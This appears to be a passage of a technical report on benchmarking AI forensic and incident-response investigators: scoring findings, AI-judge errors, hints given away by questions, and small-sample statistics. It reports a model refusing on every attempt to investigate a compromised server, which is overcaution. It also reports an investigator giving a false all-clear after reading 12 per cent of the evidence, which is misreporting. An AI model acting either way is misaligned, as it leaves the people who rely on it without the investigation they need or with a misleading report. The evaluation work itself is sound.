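The last entry in the payroll key is that the intruder deleted the archive. Suppose the archive's name was payroll.zip and the key words the entry as "The intruder deleted payroll.zip after sending it out". Three investigators write about the deletion:

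| Finding | True? | Contains "payroll.zip"? | Word overlap with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The intruder deleted payroll.zip once the transfer had finished" | Yes | Yes | 0.47 |
| "After the upload, someone wiped the archive of pay records" | Yes | No | 0.11 |
| "The intruder never deleted payroll.zip after sending it out" | No | Yes | 0.94 |

The last column uses ROUGE-L, a standard measure of word overlap. It finds the longest series of words that occurs in both sentences in the same order, even with other words in between. The first finding shares a four-word series with the key ("the intruder deleted payroll.zip"). The finding has nine words and the key entry has eight, so the F1 version of the score is 2 × 4 / (9 + 8) = 0.47.

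A program that looks for the file name would accept the first and third findings and reject the second, even though the second is true and the third is false. A program that accepts any overlap above 0.42, the threshold in SIR-Bench, would make the same mistakes. No threshold would separate the true findings from the false one, because the false one has the highest score. A person would accept the first two and reject the third, and so should a good AI judge, a language model that compares the two texts and decides whether they match.

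Exact matching is still the best method for hashes and network addresses, where a single wrong character means a different file or machine. Amouyal and colleagues use it for addresses and leave the written findings to an AI judge. Exact matching usually errs by being too strict. In a test on open-ended questions, *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that it rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. A looser rule, which only required the answer to contain the expected text, rejected 19 correct answers and accepted two wrong ones. The looser rule is riskier with a long report, where the agent might mention an address only to say that it is harmless.

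Radiology has the same trouble with negation, and *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) offers a good solution. It first pairs findings that concern the same thing, then checks whether they agree. For example, it pairs "no pulmonary edema" with "moderate pulmonary edema" (fluid in the lungs) and counts one contradiction. Radiologists who audited the method on 60 studies confirmed 98.5 per cent of its matches and 93.6 per cent of the errors it counted. Under this approach, the third payroll finding would pair with the right key entry and then fail the comparison.

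### Right verdicts from thin investigations

SIR-Bench, Amazon's April 2026 benchmark, relies on word overlap. Begimher and colleagues started with 129 patterns from anonymised records of real incidents and replayed them in purpose-built cloud environments. A language model then varied the names, regions, times and techniques, and engineers rejected about 15 per cent of the variations. This produced 794 cases, many of them closely related.

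The benchmark scores the verdict separately from the evidence. A finding counts as new only if it was absent from the alert, is independent evidence for or against an attack, and required the agent to query a tool. To match findings with the key, the researchers first tried an AI judge, but human annotators often disagreed with it. They chose ROUGE-L instead because it is fast, costs little to run, and always gives the same result. They tested a range of thresholds and kept 0.42, which agreed best with the annotators, at 91.3 per cent.

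The 91.3 per cent agreement is close to the 94.2 per cent that the researchers report between annotators. But it comes from the same labels they used to choose the threshold, so agreement on new reports would probably be a little lower. The method could also fail on every negation and still score this high if negations were rare.

Amazon's agent, the only one tested, recognised 97.1 per cent of attacks but covered only 41.9 per cent of the new findings, as mentioned earlier. In some categories the gap is much wider:

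| Category | Attacks detected | False alarms dismissed | New findings covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 97.3% | 76.8% | 41.9% |
| Password guessing | 99.3% | 61.0% | 35.7% |
| Misconfiguration | 94.0% | 82.7% | 25.2% |
| Malicious file execution | 96.3% | 47.8% | 18.0% |

With malicious files, the agent gave the right verdict on nearly every attack but found less than a fifth of what the answer key listed. It also labeled more than half of the false alarms in that category as attacks, so its high detection rate is weak evidence of skill, as with Gemini in AuditBench. Checking its choice of tools would not have exposed the problem, because it used every expected tool in every investigation.

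Begimher and colleagues attribute the low score to missing data. The agent had only CloudTrail, Amazon's log of actions in a cloud account, which doesn't record what programs do on an individual machine. This explanation is only partly convincing, because the engineers who wrote the key were supposed to remove any finding that the available logs could not support. If they did, the missing data should not have lowered the score. Either some unsupported findings stayed in the key, or the agent missed evidence that was in the logs.

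### Totals that don't fit the categories

Begimher and colleagues also report how often the agent made at least five new findings in an attack case:

| Category | Attack cases | Share with five or more new findings |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 186 | 61.2% |
| Password guessing | 135 | 42.2% |
| Misconfiguration | 100 | 37.8% |
| Malicious file execution | 54 | 7.4% |
| Reported overall | 475 | 68.4% |

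The overall share of cases with at least five new findings is reported as 68.4 per cent, which is impossible because it is higher than the share in every category. Weighting the four categories by their number of cases gives 44.8 per cent. The reported figure is also higher than the overall share with at least three new findings, 64.6 per cent, although every case with at least five findings also has at least three.

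Other totals have similar problems. The reported overall coverage of new findings, 41.9 per cent, is the same as the figure for the best category, which is impossible for an average when the other categories are lower. Weighted by cases, coverage is about 34 per cent. The category figures for false alarms imply that 68.6 per cent were dismissed, not the reported 73.4. If 68.6 per cent is right, precision when one alert in a hundred is real would be about 3.0 per cent, not the 3.6 per cent calculated earlier from the published total.

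The combined score for verdicts also contains a mistake. Begimher and colleagues say they weight detection more heavily than dismissal, but their printed formula gives dismissal more weight and produces 0.75. They report 0.942, which is close to the result with the two terms swapped.

These inconsistencies don't show that the agent did badly. The totals and the category figures may come from different sets of runs, or someone may have copied a row wrongly. An outsider cannot tell which figures are correct, but could find out in minutes from a file with one line per case, listing the category, verdict, expected findings and matches. Testers should release such a file with every benchmark, as NIST does with its raw logs.

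Begimher and colleagues said they planned to release the cases, labels and replay software, but no public copy appears to exist as of early December 2026. SecRespond, by contrast, has a public dataset page. Openness matters more for Begimher and colleagues' work because they tested Amazon's own agent, and AWS (2025) had already announced a commercial investigator that uses the same kinds of data.

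### How AI judges go wrong

Most newer benchmarks use AI judges, which can recognise a paraphrase but make two kinds of error. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) defines a rate for each. The false-accept rate is the share of absent items that the judge marks as present, and the false-reject rate is the share of present items that it marks as absent.

Call these rates a and b, and let R be the investigator's true recall. The judge credits a share 1 − b of the findings that are in the report and a share a of those that are not, so

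measured recall = R × (1 − b) + (1 − R) × a = a + R × (1 − a − b)

Suppose a is 0.10 and b is 0.05. The payroll report's true recall of 0.60 is then measured as 0.61, so the judge looks almost perfect. But a poor report's recall would rise from 0.20 to 0.27 and an excellent one's would fall from 0.90 to 0.865, shrinking the gap between them by 15 per cent. A tester who knows a and b can correct for this, as long as both rates are similar for every investigator.

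How often a judge errs depends on what it has to read. In *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2026) checked a sample that included 132 submitted answers and found no mistakes by their judge, but they point out that each answer was a single short string. For longer findings, Amouyal and colleagues agreed with their judge in 98 of 100 cases. However, they were reviewing verdicts the judge had already given, and it is easier to agree with a verdict than to reach the same one independently. The expert who checked SecRespond's three judges did not see their scores, which is a harder test.

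AI judges do worse on less clear-cut material. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, an AI judge agreed with people 88.3 per cent of the time. It often passed generic answers that left out a necessary name, such as the ministry responsible, and tended to reject answers that gave more detail than a short reference answer. Both faults would matter in an incident report, where "the intruder used a compromised account" is much less useful than the account's name. More worryingly, in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026), an established judging method passed 23 of 47 failed attempts at a simulated shopping task, and a method designed to be less generous still passed 22.

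An AI judge can explain its assessment sensibly and still give the wrong score. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes AI judges marking students' mathematics. In two of its examples, the judge named the student's main error but still gave too many marks.

Judges may also disregard the key. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that they often fail to follow a reference answer that conflicts with what they learned in training. The researchers created these conflicts by swapping in wrong answers, which few real keys would contain. But a tester who invents an incident can easily create a conflict by accident, for example by giving the intruder an address that belongs to a well-known company. Testers should use addresses reserved for documentation or tell the judge that the key overrides its own knowledge.

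The same judge can also give different verdicts on the same input. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times each with the same instructions. When comparing chatbot conversations, the most consistent model gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3 per cent of cases. On a simpler task, deciding whether a summary was faithful to an article, a majority vote over three runs raised that model's accuracy from 79.4 to 80.6 per cent. Newer judges are probably more consistent. Voting removes some of the random error, but it does not correct a judge that consistently scores too generously.

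Haldar and Hockenmaier also explain why a high agreement figure can mean little. Suppose 95 per cent of the findings in a sample are matches. Two judges who each said "match" at random 95 per cent of the time would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 per cent of the findings. The tester should therefore publish the two error rates separately, or use a measure of agreement that corrects for chance.

To estimate those rates, people need to mark a random sample that includes pairs the judge rejected, without seeing the judge's verdicts. *FactReview* (2026), which matches claims about scientific papers, included rejected pairs in its audit of 600 and found that 96.4 per cent of the accepted matches were right and that the method had caught 94.1 per cent of the true ones. Letting the judge answer "unknown" also helps. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026)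 counts these answers separately, because a large number of them is a sign of a problem with the judge rather than the agent.

### What a question gives away

A tester can avoid most of this by asking questions with short answers. ExCyTIn-Bench does this with logs from Alpine Ski House, a fictional company on Microsoft's cloud, where Wu and colleagues staged eight attacks. For each attack, they drew a graph that links every alert to the accounts, addresses and other items it mentions. Software picks two alerts, and a language model writes a question that starts from one alert and whose answer is an item linked to the other. This produced 7,542 questions, of which 589 form the test.

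The graph also allows partial credit. In the payroll case, a question might start from the scheduled task and ask for the address that received the stolen files. The path to the answer runs through the clerk's computer and then payroll.zip. The right address earns 1 point. An agent that gives the wrong address but names payroll.zip in its answer earns 0.4. If it also names the computer, it earns 0.4 + 0.4² = 0.56. Each step back from the answer is worth 0.4 times as much as the step after it.

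The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 0.606. That score includes partial credit, so it does not mean the model answered 60.6 per cent of the questions correctly. Newer models may do much better.

The scoring also rewards hedging. If an agent submits two addresses and one is right, the judge accepts the answer, because the security experts Wu and colleagues consulted thought narrowing the search to two was useful. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) does the opposite for factual questions, marking an answer wrong if it offers conflicting candidates. The lenient rule makes sense for an assistant whose work an analyst will check, but the strict rule is safer if the company might automatically block every address in the report.

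The larger problem is that a question contains facts. "Which outside address received payroll.zip from the clerk's computer?" reveals that an archive named payroll.zip existed and left the network. The investigator in the original example failed to report that the archive had left, but could hardly have missed it if the tester had asked this question.

Such hints seemed to help GPT-4o in one experiment. Its average score barely fell, from 0.260 to 0.248, when it had to search 44 days of logs instead of only those from the incident. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the questions, which tend to mention when things happened. The score rose to 0.459 when the database contained only alerts, the source of the questions. A good score on this benchmark therefore depends partly on finding the right row in the alert tables, but a real intruder may not have triggered any alert.

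In SIABench, the March 2026 benchmark that separates triage from deep analysis, Jajodia and colleagues try to remove the hints from the questions. The deep analysis incidents come from websites that train security analysts, and the original questions often assumed the answer. One asked for the address responsible for "the port scan activity" (an intruder's search for open network services). The researchers changed it to ask whether there was any evidence of port scanning and, if so, which address was responsible.

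The new wording changed how models investigated. GPT-4o-mini looked at total traffic when given the original question and named the wrong computer. With the new wording, it looked at connections to individual ports and named the right one. In another case, the original question gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a clue by asking for the full address of a PHP file (a type of web page) that the attacker had visited. The model searched the computer's memory for ".php" and found the address. When the question mentioned only "a file", the model searched for programs and compressed archives and missed the address.

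Even the revised questions reveal that port scanning is worth checking, and the agent receives them one at a time, like a plan for the investigation. Jajodia and colleagues acknowledge that this guidance remains and say they were testing the skills of a junior analyst, who would often receive specific questions. The scores make sense only in light of this guidance. Claude 4.5 Sonnet fully solved only 8 of the 25 incidents, but it answered an average of 81.7 per cent of the questions in each incident correctly, according to an AI judge. Its failures often had a common cause. For example, if it could not extract a malicious file, it also got the later questions about that file wrong.

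SIABench's triage alerts give away much less, because the question is always whether the alert is a false alarm. GPT-5 correctly classified 98 of 100 alerts from one dataset and 34 of 35 from another, but these scores measure only triage.

A tester could get the convenience of short answers without giving the investigator hints. The investigator would see only the alert and write its report. A separate model, with no access to the evidence, would then answer the questions from that report. If the report never mentions where the archive went, the model should answer "unknown", and the investigator would get no credit.

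### Letting each finding count once

Even a judge that reads perfectly can give too much credit if the scoring lets one finding match several entries. Suppose a report on the payroll case contains three findings:

| Finding | Key entries it could match |
|---|---|
| A. "The intruder stole payroll data" | Opened the payroll folder; packed 412 files; archive left the network |
| B. "The intruder packed 412 files into an archive" | Packed 412 files |
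| C. "Someone created an archive of 412 files on the clerk's computer" | Packed 412 files |

If every possible match counts, the vague finding A alone matches all three entries. B and C add nothing to recall, but both count as correct, so the report appears to have perfect precision and recall. SIR-Bench may have this weakness, because it compares each expected finding with every claim in the report and describes no limit on how many findings one claim can match.

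*From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) solves this for agents that look for security weaknesses. An AI judge first lists every plausible match, using a deliberately lenient standard. An algorithm then chooses the largest set of pairs that uses each finding and each key entry at most once. In the example, B is matched to "packed 412 files", A is matched to one of the other two entries, and C is left unmatched as a duplicate. The report now covers two of the three entries.

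The algorithm has to consider all the pairs together. A program that matched findings one at a time might give "packed 412 files" to A, leaving nothing for B or C, and the report would cover only one entry. With F findings, K key entries and M pairs in the largest set, precision is M / F and recall is M / K. Here both are 2/3. *Evidence-Grounded Constraint Checking in Construction Documents* (2026) counts every leftover finding as a false positive, but C is true and repeats B. A better method reports duplicates separately and leaves them out of F, which makes precision 2/2 here. Any other leftover finding should go to the adjudicator.

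One-to-one matching can give too little credit to a report that puts several facts in one sentence. "Someone abroad logged in to the clerk's account at 02:14 on Tuesday" covers two entries in the payroll key but would earn credit for only one. FactReview splits compound statements before matching them. RadMatch does the same but also lets groups match, so one finding about fluid around both lungs can match separate findings for the left and the right. Splitting is simpler for incident reports, as long as the tester splits the key the same way.

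Finding A still gets credit for one entry, even though it doesn't identify a folder, file or destination. No matching algorithm can prevent this, because the problem is what the judge accepts as plausible. The tester has to specify in each key entry which details a finding must contain. Conde and colleagues warn that if an entry is too specific, investigators who reached the same fact through different evidence will get no credit. For the archive leaving the network, a reasonable entry would require the report to say that the payroll files went to an outside address, and accept either the firewall log or the memory image as proof.

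## Error conditions and evidence that was not examined

Disks with damaged areas are common in forensic work, so an imaging tool has to fail in a way that its user will notice. NIST's *Digital Data Acquisition Tool Specification* (2004), a public draft, requires a tool that still can't read a sector after retrying to notify the user of the type of error and its location. The tool must also put harmless filler in the copy in place of the missing data, such as zeros or a text explaining that the data did not come from the disk. Without the notice, an examiner could mistake a run of zeros for an empty area or for the work of a wiping program.

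CFTT also tests tools on damaged and falsified hives, the files in which Windows stores its registry. For NIST's *A Windows Registry Dataset* (2018), staff overwrote parts of intact hives, such as the header or the last half, and altered others as someone hiding evidence might. In one altered hive, an entry's list of sub-entries leads back to its own parent, so a carelessly written tool would loop forever. In another, a falsified count hides four sub-entries.

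NIST's *Windows Registry Forensic Tool Specification* (2018) requires a tool to notify the user of abnormal information in corrupted or manipulated registry hives without crashing. A tool can often detect such information because a hive records the same sizes and counts in several places, and a falsified count will contradict the others. The tool does not have to recover what is hidden, since a warning is enough to make an examiner look more closely. Wickramasekara and colleagues list five CFTT cases with corrupted hives and fifteen with manipulated ones. An F1 score for the recovered entries would be the same with or without the warning, so a tester has to check for the warning separately.

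An AI investigator reads evidence through tools like these, so a warning can be missing from its report either because the tool didn't issue it or because the investigator received it and left it out.

### How often and under what conditions

An error condition is a circumstance in which something goes wrong, such as an unreadable sector or a damaged log, whereas an error rate is how often it goes wrong. *Establishing Confidence in Digital and Multimedia Evidence Forensic Results* (2018), guidance from the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), explains why forensic examiners need to know the error conditions. ASTM, a standards organisation, also adopted the guidance as a standard, according to NIST's *Demonstrating Confidence in the Reliability of Digital Forensic Tools* (2021).

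Like Lyle, SWGDE distinguishes random errors from systematic ones, which recur whenever a particular condition is met. Hashing can produce both. Two different files can have the same hash by chance, but with the MD5 algorithm the probability for a given pair is 1 in 2¹²⁸, which is practically zero. If a hashing program adds stray characters to the end of each line of a text file before calculating the hash, it will get text files wrong and all other files right. If 50 of the 1,000 files on a disk are text files, its error rate is 5 per cent, and if 600 are, the rate is 60 per cent. SWGDE points out that such a rate would be useless for any other case, and the same was true of an error rate for dd's missing sector.

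Error rates also require a stable population, and computers change too fast to provide one. Solid-state drives move files and may erase deleted material by themselves, so a recovery rate measured on older magnetic disks is a poor guide to recovery from these drives. SWGDE still recommends including error rates where they can be calculated, as part of a wider account of what could have gone wrong and what the examiner did about it.

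Nelson and Garfinkel (2015), in *Measuring Systematic and Random Error in Digital Forensics*, predicted that machine learning would add statistical errors, which arise when a model happens not to fit the computer it is examining. Repeated runs would show how often an AI investigator misreads an unfamiliar log. But if a limit in its harness cuts off the same evidence every time, repeating the test might not reveal the limit.

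### Seven classes of investigator error

SWGDE lists incompleteness, inaccuracy and misinterpretation as the main types of tool error, and leaves misinterpretation largely to the training and peer review of human examiners. With an AI investigator, interpretation is part of the system under test, so a tester needs a longer list. The list below is illustrative, like the eight assertions.

| Class | Example | Test that provokes it |
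|---|---|---|
| Invented artefact | The report cites a malware scan that no tool ran | Leave out an artefact that such cases usually contain, then look up every citation |
| Real artefact over-read | A record shows that a wiping program ran, and the report concludes that the user destroyed evidence | Open a wiping program and close it without using it |
| Unread source treated as clean | The investigator never opens the firewall log but reports that no data left the network | Put the only trace of an act in a source that no alert mentions |
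| Tool failure passed over | A tool stops halfway through a damaged log, and the report treats the output as complete | Damage a log, or make a tool return an error or a shortened result |
| Premature stop | The investigator finds one scheduled task and finishes without looking for other ways back in | Plant two ways of keeping access, only one of which raises an alert |
| Refusal | The model declines to examine a computer | Include malicious code and stolen passwords in the evidence, and count every refusal |
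| Altered evidence | A command changes the dates of files on the disk | Supply a writable copy and compare hashes before and after |

The classes can overlap, because a failure in a tool often becomes a false statement in the report. SWGDE gives the example of a recovered browser file that lists websites and the number of visits to each. The user visited a page about chloroform once and a page about chlorophyll 74 times. If the tool loses the middle of the file, the name of the first page ends up next to the count for the second, and the user appears to have visited the chloroform page 74 times. An investigator that read only this output could interpret it correctly and still report something false. The tester should use the transcript to find where the error started, and record both that point and the resulting false statement.

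Models often stopped too early in SecRespond, where they followed the alerts and rarely searched the whole server. A checklist can cause the same problem. Wang and colleagues suspect that GLM-5.1 did worse on some servers with their general routine because it stopped once it had covered the routine's categories.

A reader can easily spot a refusal, and a script can check whether a cited artefact exists. An unread source is harder to notice, because every statement in the report may be true even if the report gives the false impression that the investigator looked everywhere.

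### A packet limit and a false all-clear

VERDICT is an open-source AI investigator whose developer publishes its failures in some detail. Its *Accuracy Report* describes the failures by type, and its *Dataset Documentation* gives the technical causes and the scores.

One test case, Nitroba, is a recording of network traffic that includes harassing messages sent through anonymous email services. On its first run, VERDICT reported no findings and gave the whole recording the verdict "NO_EVIL". Its tool for reading network traffic had stopped after 10,000 of the 83,153 packets (the small units in which networks carry data), or 12 per cent of the recording. The harassing messages were in the unread part, roughly between packets 79,800 and 83,100.

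Raising the limit exposed a second fault. The last packet in the recording was incomplete, so the program that reads the packets ended with an error after listing all the readable ones, and VERDICT discarded the whole list. VERDICT also could not recognise anonymous email services, and a later step merged all the findings from one tool call into a single finding. After the developer fixed these faults, VERDICT reported all five expected findings. The repairs worked on Nitroba, but this is weak evidence that they would work on other recordings, because the developer had the Nitroba recording while making them.

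An error rate could easily have hidden the packet limit. If a test set had contained 19 short recordings and Nitroba, and VERDICT had failed only on Nitroba, it would have been right in 95 per cent of cases. That figure would be useless to a company with a busy network, because almost all its recordings would exceed 10,000 packets. A tester can look for such limits by adding more and more ordinary traffic before the incriminating packets. If a finding disappears once the recording reaches a certain length, the investigator probably has a reading limit.

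Each live run of VERDICT produces a coverage list that marks every type of evidence as parsed (converted into a usable form), failed, unsupported or not supplied. The accuracy report states the principle: "Parser failure is a coverage limitation, not evidence of absence." For a run on Windows event logs alone, the list marked four other types as not supplied, including memory and network traffic, so a reader can see that the result does not cover them.

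These four labels would not have exposed the packet limit, however, because the recording would have counted as parsed even though VERDICT had parsed only the first 12 per cent of it. A good coverage list also needs amounts, such as "10,000 of 83,153 packets", and the period they cover.

VERDICT's other published score is for NIST's Hacking Case, the abandoned notebook linked to "Mr. Evil". It found 7 of the 14 findings on the developer's answer key, up from 1 in an earlier version but still below the developer's own pass mark of 71 per cent. The documentation names all seven misses:

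- search history
- the history of USB devices
- emails recovered from raw data
- browser history
- Windows XP event logs
- stored thumbnails of pictures
- named pipes, which programs use to exchange data

According to the developer, VERDICT could not yet read any of these seven types of evidence. It found everything on the key in the types it could read and nothing in the others, so its recall of 50 per cent should not be read as the chance that it will overlook any given trace. If an investigation depended entirely on browser history, VERDICT's recall would be zero.

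Combining the two cases into one score would hide the problem with browser history. The mean of 5/5 and 7/14 is 75 per cent, while pooling the findings gives 12/19, or 63 per cent. The developer publishes neither figure and recommends reporting accuracy for each case and each type of evidence.

VERDICT's accuracy report is more useful as a model for reporting failures than as evidence of reliability. The developer had scored only 2 of the 15 public cases in the documentation and does not publish the full output of the runs. The report identifies overclaiming from thin evidence as the main type of hallucination in testing, but gives no counts. To reduce overclaiming, VERDICT won't confirm that a program ran unless at least two types of artefact support it. This precaution is sensible, but it will leave some true findings unconfirmed when only one trace has survived.

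### When the answer is "cannot be determined"

VERDICT should have concluded the Nitroba run by reporting that it could not tell whether the recording contained anything suspicious. To find out whether an investigator will give that answer, a tester needs cases where it is correct.

The weight of an empty result depends on how thorough the search was. In one SWGDE example, a laboratory wipes 100 files from a disk to test a tool it wrote to recover the names of deleted files. The tool lists 75 of the names and no false ones. SWGDE concludes that the tool is effective, but that nobody may claim its list is complete.

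Suppose an examiner using this tool wants to know whether a suspect's disk once held a particular file, and the name is not on the list. Let p be the probability that the disk held the file, as judged before the search, and d the probability that the tool would list the name if it did. If the tool never invents names, the probability after an empty result is

p × (1 − d) / (p × (1 − d) + 1 − p)

With p = 0.5 and d = 0.75, the probability that the file existed falls to 0.2, which does not rule it out. If the tool could not read the relevant part of the disk, d is 0 and the probability stays at 0.5, so the search provides no evidence either way. The developer's principle about parser failure is therefore right for sources that a tool could not read. An empty result from a source it did read is some evidence of absence, and that evidence is stronger when the tool is more thorough.

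The calculation needs a value of d for the case at hand. The 75 per cent comes from one test disk. If the tool always misses files with very long names, for example, then d is 0 for those files, and an average rate would give the examiner false confidence here too.

A single undecidable case is a poor test because an investigator could pass it by hedging about everything. It is better to build three versions of the same case. In the payroll example, the question could be whether the archive left the company's network:

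| Firewall log | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Complete, with a transfer of the archive to an outside address | Yes |
| Complete, with no such transfer | No, at least not through this firewall |
| Missing from 02:00 to 03:00 | Cannot be determined |

An investigator that always answers "cannot be determined" will get one of the three versions right. For full credit on the third version, its report should also identify the missing hour and name a source that might settle the question, such as the internet provider's records.

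Removing an hour from the firewall log does not hide the transfer if the memory image also shows it. For the second of the three versions, the tester needs to stage the intrusion again with a transfer that fails, because deleting the transfer from the log would leave traces of it elsewhere.

VERDICT's test set includes a different kind of undecidable case, a disk that contains encryption software. Owning such software does not prove malice, so the expected verdict is "INDETERMINATE", and "SUSPICIOUS" fails. The developer had prepared this case but not yet run it. The scorer is more lenient when a verdict is too uncertain. After the repairs, VERDICT returned "INDETERMINATE" on Nitroba and passed, although the answer key expected "SUSPICIOUS". An investigator that always returned "INDETERMINATE" would therefore pass the verdict check on both cases. It would still have to report the expected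 findings, which limits the problem, but a tester should count unnecessary uncertainty as an error.

### Averages and one model's refusal

SecRespond's published results show how an average can hide an error condition even when the benchmark reports every score. Two models with similar overall detection scores had very different results on Windows:

| Model | Eight Linux servers (%) | Two Windows servers (%) | All ten (%) |
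|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.4 | 77.8 | 78.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 82.5 | 51.8 | 76.3 |

Two servers are too few to show that Windows itself was the cause, because the attacks on them also differed. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, scored 58.1 per cent on one and 89.5 per cent on the other. But a company that mostly uses Windows should test GLM-5.1 further before relying on it, even though the overall scores would give it no reason to.

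Refusals make averages harder to interpret. The server that Claude Opus 4.7 refused to investigate, on every attempt, had been attacked through a malicious software package that spreads itself and steals passwords. Wang and colleagues disclose the refusal in a footnote and leave that server out of the model's average. Its other nine detection scores add up to 710.9, so

710.9 / 9 = 79.0 per cent

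710.9 / 10 = 71.1 per cent

Opus 4.7 ranks first of the 23 models by the first figure and eighth by the second, which counts the refusal as zero. Its planning score would fall from 65.7 to 59.2 per cent, below Claude Sonnet 4.5's 61.2 per cent.

A refusal should arguably count as zero, because a company with a compromised server needs a report and would not have received one. Leaving the server out also rewards Opus 4.7 for refusing, since it is arithmetically the same as giving it 79.0 per cent on that server, where the other 22 models averaged 58.1 per cent. Opus 4.7 would have needed about 71.5 per cent there to stay in first place, and only five of the other models scored that high.

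A refusal does not show how well a model investigates. Scoring it as zero would treat Opus 4.7 like a model that studied the server and found nothing, although nobody knows what Opus 4.7 would have found. On the nine servers that all the models investigated, Opus 4.7 has a small lead. A refusal is also safer than a confident false report, because the company knows immediately that it needs another investigator.

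The effect of a refusal therefore depends on whether the company can use another model. If it passed the refused server to Opus 4.6, which scored 81.5 per cent there, the two models together would average (710.9 + 81.5) / 10 = 79.2 per cent, better than any single model in the benchmark. If it had only Opus 4.7, 71.1 per cent would be the fairer estimate.

Benchmarks should report both averages, with the number of refusals beside them in the main table. Scoring refusals as zero is the better default for ranking models as complete investigators, because a company buys a system to handle whatever incident occurs. Comparisons of investigative skill are better limited to the cases that every model attempted.

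### A model report form

SWGDE includes sample reports that disclose uncertainty. One states that NIST had tested an earlier version of the phone tool, that neither NIST nor the laboratory had tested the tool on the model of phone in the case, and that some contacts might be missing. SWGDE wants reports to make any use of an untested tool obvious.

The example form below applies that approach to one run of an AI investigator on the invented payroll case. It lists the counts and error conditions before any average. Entries such as "not tested" should stay in the form because a reader could mistake a missing line for a pass.

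| Part | What to enter | Payroll example |
|---|---|---|
| System | Model, harness, versions, instructions and dates | Model A, harness 1.4, standard instructions, 9 March 2026 |
| Evidence and key | Case, version of the key and source of the ground truth | Payroll case, key 1.0 with ten entries, staged by the tester |
| Runs | Number attempted, finished, refused and cut short | One attempted and finished |
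| Results | Counts for each case | 6 of 10 expected findings reported; 2 of 8 reported findings false |
| Misses | Each missed finding and where its evidence lies | Fake login page (browser history); payroll folder opened (file server log); archive sent out (firewall log); archive deleted (disk image) |
| False findings | Each one and its class | Company backup blamed on the intruder (over-read); malware family named from a scan that no tool ran (invented artefact) |
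| Coverage | How much of each source the investigator read, and why it did not read the rest | Disk image read in part; file server and firewall logs never opened, reason unknown |
| Error conditions | When the system fails, what happens and whether the failure recurs | Did not disclose unopened logs; seen once, trigger unknown |
| Undecidable questions | Results on all three versions of each case | Not tested |
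| Benign cases | Number run and number of false accusations | Not tested |
| Evidence integrity | Hash comparison and attempted write commands | All hashes match; write commands not tested |
| Averages | Any average, and how it counts refusals and unfinished runs | None, because there was only one case |
| Records | Where to find the transcripts, reports and individual scores | Published with the form |

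## Repeated runs, small samples and related cases

The example form for the payroll case covers one run on one incident. A second run might go differently, and the investigator might do worse on another incident. A large corpus helps with both problems, but less than its size suggests if many of its cases are variants of one another. A single score doesn't show how much results vary between runs or incidents, or how many of the cases are related.

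### What 7 out of 14 can show

VERDICT found 7 of the 14 expected findings in NIST's Hacking Case. If, for now, each finding counts as an independent trial with the same chance of success, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for that chance is 23 to 77 per cent. The method used to calculate it gives a range that contains the true chance in at least 95 per cent of such tests. The result is therefore compatible with an investigator that finds anywhere from about a quarter to about three quarters of what it should.

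Even a perfect score leaves the true reporting rate uncertain. An investigator with a 76.8 per cent chance of reporting each finding would report all 14 about once in 40 tests (0.768¹⁴ ≈ 0.025), so the confidence interval for 14 out of 14 starts at about 77 per cent. To raise the lower end to 95 per cent, the investigator would need to report 72 out of 72 findings.

The more familiar formula for an interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of trials. It works reasonably well for 7 out of 14, giving 24 to 76 per cent. For 14 out of 14 it gives 100 to 100 per cent, which wrongly implies certainty that the investigator never misses anything. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, a result about large samples, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. Most of the incident corpora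 described so far have far fewer incidents.

### Findings from the same incident

The coin-toss assumption is wrong for findings that come from one incident, because they tend to be found or missed together. All seven of VERDICT's misses involved types of evidence it could not read. In the payroll case, an investigator that noticed the archive early would probably also find out who made it, where it went and what happened to it. Fourteen findings from one computer are therefore weaker evidence about the next computer than fourteen findings from fourteen computers would be, and the real uncertainty range is wider than 23 to 77 per cent.

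In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested models on a public investigation exercise from Splunk, a maker of log-search software. Its 31 scored questions cover only two incidents, a defaced website and a ransomware infection. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 93.9 per cent of the points. To estimate the uncertainty, they repeatedly drew questions at random, allowing repeats, and recalculated the score each time, which gave an interval of 82.7 to 99.5 per cent.

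That interval reflects how the result could vary with the choice of questions about these two incidents. It doesn't measure how Opus would do on a third incident, so the researchers are right to call their intervals descriptive. Drawing whole incidents at random, instead of questions, would be better in principle, but two incidents are too few for that to be useful.

A small test can still be useful for comparing two models. GPT-5.5 scored 81.0 per cent, with an interval of 64.1 to 96.4 that overlaps heavily with Opus's. But in a question-by-question comparison, Opus led by 12.8 points, with an interval of 0.9 to 27.4. A hard question lowers both scores, so it adds much less uncertainty to the difference than to either score. Testers should give competing investigators the same cases and compare their results case by case.

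### How much a variant adds

SIR-Bench has 794 cases, but they come from 129 patterns. An agent that recognises one case of stolen cloud credentials will probably recognise another with different names and a different region. The intra-class correlation, r, measures this similarity as the share of the variation in results that lies between patterns rather than within them. If r is 0, variants of a pattern are as informative as unrelated cases, and if r is 1, the agent succeeds on all of them or fails on all of them.

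Kish gave a formula for this in 1965, for surveys that sample people in groups:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of cases per group. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the average group size is a reasonable approximation when groups differ in size. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the number of independent cases that would carry the same information. SIR-Bench has 794 cases in 129 groups, so m is about 6.2. Assuming r is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 5.2 × 0.5 = 3.6, and the set carries about as much information as 220 independent cases.

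| Assumed r | Equivalent independent cases | Margin of error on a score of 75% |
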